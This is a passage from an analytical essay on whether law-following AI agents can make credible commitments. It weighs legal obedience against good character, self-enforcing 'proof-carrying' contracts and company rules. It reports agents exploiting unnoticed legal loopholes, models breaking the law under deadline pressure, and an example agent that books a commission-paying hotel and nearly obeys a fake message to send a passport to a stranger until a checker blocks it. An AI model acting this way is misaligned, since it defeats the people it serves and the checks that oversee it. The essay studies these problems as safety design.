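Lawyers also have methods for narrowing down what a text means, such as following earlier decisions and applying standard rules of interpretation, and Kolt and colleagues recommend that AI systems use them. But a company can use these methods to interpret its own constitution, and researchers have already tried this. The company can't so easily provide an independent court. If the supplier and the buyer's agent disagree about a contract, a judge who works for neither can settle it, and the supplier can ask its own lawyer beforehand how the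 judge would probably rule.

Relying on courts is also risky, because if every law-following agent obeyed the latest ruling, one judge with unusual views could change the behavior of all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that about three judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law that governs these agents.

A capable agent may also find ways to obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Kolt and colleagues discuss "legal zero-days", loopholes that nobody has noticed yet. As a remedy, they suggest that agents treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, as conscientious citizens do, instead of as a list of penalties to avoid. No one has shown how to reliably train agents to do this, and until someone does, a supplier should lower p for a clever agent whose contract has gaps.

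### Laws that change, conflict or do wrong

A commitment to law makes an AI agent no more credible than the law itself, because the agent follows the law in force when it acts, which may not be the law others relied on. For example, a law-following agent repaying a bond with a gold clause would have honored the clause in 1932 but ignored it after Congress canceled such clauses in 1933.

For most promises, the risk that the law will change is small. If a change would leave the supplier with only 10, the supplier would still make the part for a fully law-following agent unless it thought the chance of such a change was above 40%. Private buyers can't change the law at will, and legislatures usually take longer to change it than a supplier takes to deliver. The risk is greater when the principal is a government, because a law-following agent would stop an official from breaking the law but not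 a legislature from repealing it.

An AI agent's commitment to law could still make a government more trustworthy. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, who may refuse illegal orders. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove that obstacle, but law-following agents would also refuse illegal orders, as Spinoza expected a king's ministers to do. However, a US president has some authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents that would sometimes reject the president's interpretation.

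Law's ability to change is also one of its attractions. Kolt and colleagues note that when a legislature amends a law, the standard for law-following agents changes "automatically", without any decision by the developer. But developers still have to keep the agents' knowledge of the law up to date, and legislatures often react slowly to new technology.

Laws also differ between countries. If a German supplier sells to a Brazilian buyer whose agent comes from an American company and runs on a computer in Ireland, four legal systems might apply. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the applicable law could depend on the location of the agent, its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects, and ask who should choose among these. Contracts can avoid much of this problem by naming the law that governs them. That doesn't help people who never signed a contract, such as someone the agent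 defrauds, and a developer could leave them badly protected by picking a country with weak laws.

Kolt and colleagues think a well-designed AI system clearly should not carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about cases such as a legal tax that harms a powerless minority. An agent that picks which laws to follow is harder to predict, and many such agents could weaken the rule of law. Kolt and colleagues mention international human rights law as a possible standard for exceptions, so developers would at least not choose the exceptions themselves.

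An exception for grave wrongs reduces trust in a law-abiding agent only slightly, because it affects few of the promises that others rely on. A supplier of machine parts loses nothing if the buyer's agent would refuse to help with genocide. The supplier would lose a great deal if the agent could disobey any law it considered unfair, because the agent might then decide that the price was unfair too. A general license to disobey would therefore undo most of the benefit of committing to the law.

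Even when laws aren't evil, perfect obedience would be undesirable. Most people would want an autonomous car to exceed the speed limit if its passenger were dying, and legal systems develop partly because people sometimes test or defy the rules. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should probably be able to do some things that they predict may be illegal. As with the caps and escape clauses for central banks, the question is how much discretion to allow, and the case for allowing it is stronger when others can verify that the emergency is real.

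### Promises that the law does not cover

Most promises aren't legally binding. The teacher can cancel her exam without breaking any law, and a central bank can depart from the inflation rate it announced. A law-following AI agent in either job would be no more credible than a person. People rely on each other for many things the law doesn't require, and Kolt and colleagues describe obeying the law as a lower bound on good behavior.

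The supplier might also be relying on laws that its buyer's agent doesn't obey. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to comply with a broad set of laws, but their leading examples are core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and they leave the full list for later research. An agent that obeyed only those core parts would not forge a document or bribe a judge, but it might still refuse to pay a bill, since breaking a contract is not usually a crime. In that case p would be 0 for the supplier, even if the agent had never committed an offense. The credibility argument therefore works only if agents also honor private legal duties. Kolt and colleagues include private law among the options.

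A law-following agent could still break a contract and pay damages, but it would have to pay them without making the other side sue. In the supplier's case, the damages would be the missing 50, so the supplier would get 60 either way. If the agreement had left the price open until delivery, however, the agent might be able to offer 10 legally.

People can make many promises legally binding by putting them in a contract, so O'Keefe's two firms write down both the safety standards and their agents' duty to follow them. A law-following agent makes such contracts more valuable because the other side no longer has to allow for the cost of a lawsuit. Promises that can't be defined well enough for a contract will still depend on another kind of trust.

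### Character, contracts and company rules

The supplier calculates its expected payoff from the probability that the agent will pay, whatever the agent's reason for paying. If an honest character makes that probability 0.9 and a commitment to law makes it 0.6, the supplier expects 56 from the honest agent and 44 from the law-following one. Tough-minded central bankers earned trust without a binding rule, and an AI agent with a long record of paying its debts could do so too.

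Law-following is itself a disposition that developers have to train, and O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the training methods often fail. In Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment, all but one of the models had compliance rates of 45% or less under a deadline, even when instructed to follow the law. If agents paid suppliers at that rate, our supplier would expect at most 38 and still decline.

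A commitment to law adds to an agent's character a published standard that neither side wrote. A supplier can predict what a law-abiding agent will do by reading the statute or paying a lawyer, whereas predicting an agent that weighs many values requires knowing how it weighs them. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that people disagree less about what counts as a source of law than about ethics, and that law has an official way to settle the remaining disputes. A buyer and a supplier who share few values may therefore still agree on what the buyer owes.

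Law also treats some kinds of threat differently from promises. An agent that keeps every commitment could take part in the commitment races that Kokotajlo fears. A law-following agent can bind itself to a sale but not to extortion. It can still make threats that are lawful, including the bet that Schelling's house buyer makes.

A self-enforcing contract may be a stronger rival to a commitment to law, as a way to make an AI agent credible, than good character is. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes running an agent inside a program called the Airlock, which controls everything the contract protects. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and blocks the action if the proof fails.

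In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the agent can't prove that the hotel's rating is high enough. The Airlock also stops the agent from following a fake message's instructions to send the passport to a stranger. When the agent proves that it has booked every night and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency €300 that the family deposited at the start.

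Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, given their assumptions about the Airlock and its tools, the contract's limits hold even if the agent is malicious. They doubt that legal duties could do as much, because an agent can have a duty without having any reason to care about breaking it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* reports one answer from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in which intermediaries would promise the agent some benefit for complying. That promise would not be legally enforceable, so the agent would have to decide whether to trust the intermediaries. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid the problem by having developers build in the disposition to obey, so that compliance doesn't depend on whether the agent cares about breaking the law.

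For a simple sale, the self-enforcing contract is better. If the buyer deposits 60 and the Airlock releases it when the part arrives, the supplier can make the part even if p is 0. But somebody has to write the terms in a formal language, and Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms. The contract also protects only what the parties thought to include, while law covers fraud in the negotiations and harm to people who never signed. A buyer could reasonably use both, with a deposit to cover the price and a law-following agent to cover what the contract leaves out.

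A developer could instead make its own rule, such as requiring its agents always to pay the agreed price. This would be simpler than law and would apply in every country, but the company could rewrite the rule whenever it liked. Klaassen and Schroeder make this complaint about Claude's constitution. They ask what a hospital could do if it had built its work around Claude and Anthropic then changed how the model behaves. They also quote an Anthropic spokesperson who acknowledged that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The version on Anthropic's website in late November 2026 still covers only the company's general-access models.

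A developer can also stop training its agents to obey the law, so law doesn't remove its power over them. But it can't rewrite the law or add a convenient exception. To free its agents from a legal duty, it would have to let them break the law, which it could hardly describe as a clarification. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. A developer under that requirement could not lawfully drop the commitment in secret, and people who deal with its agents would have a chance to stop before spending anything.
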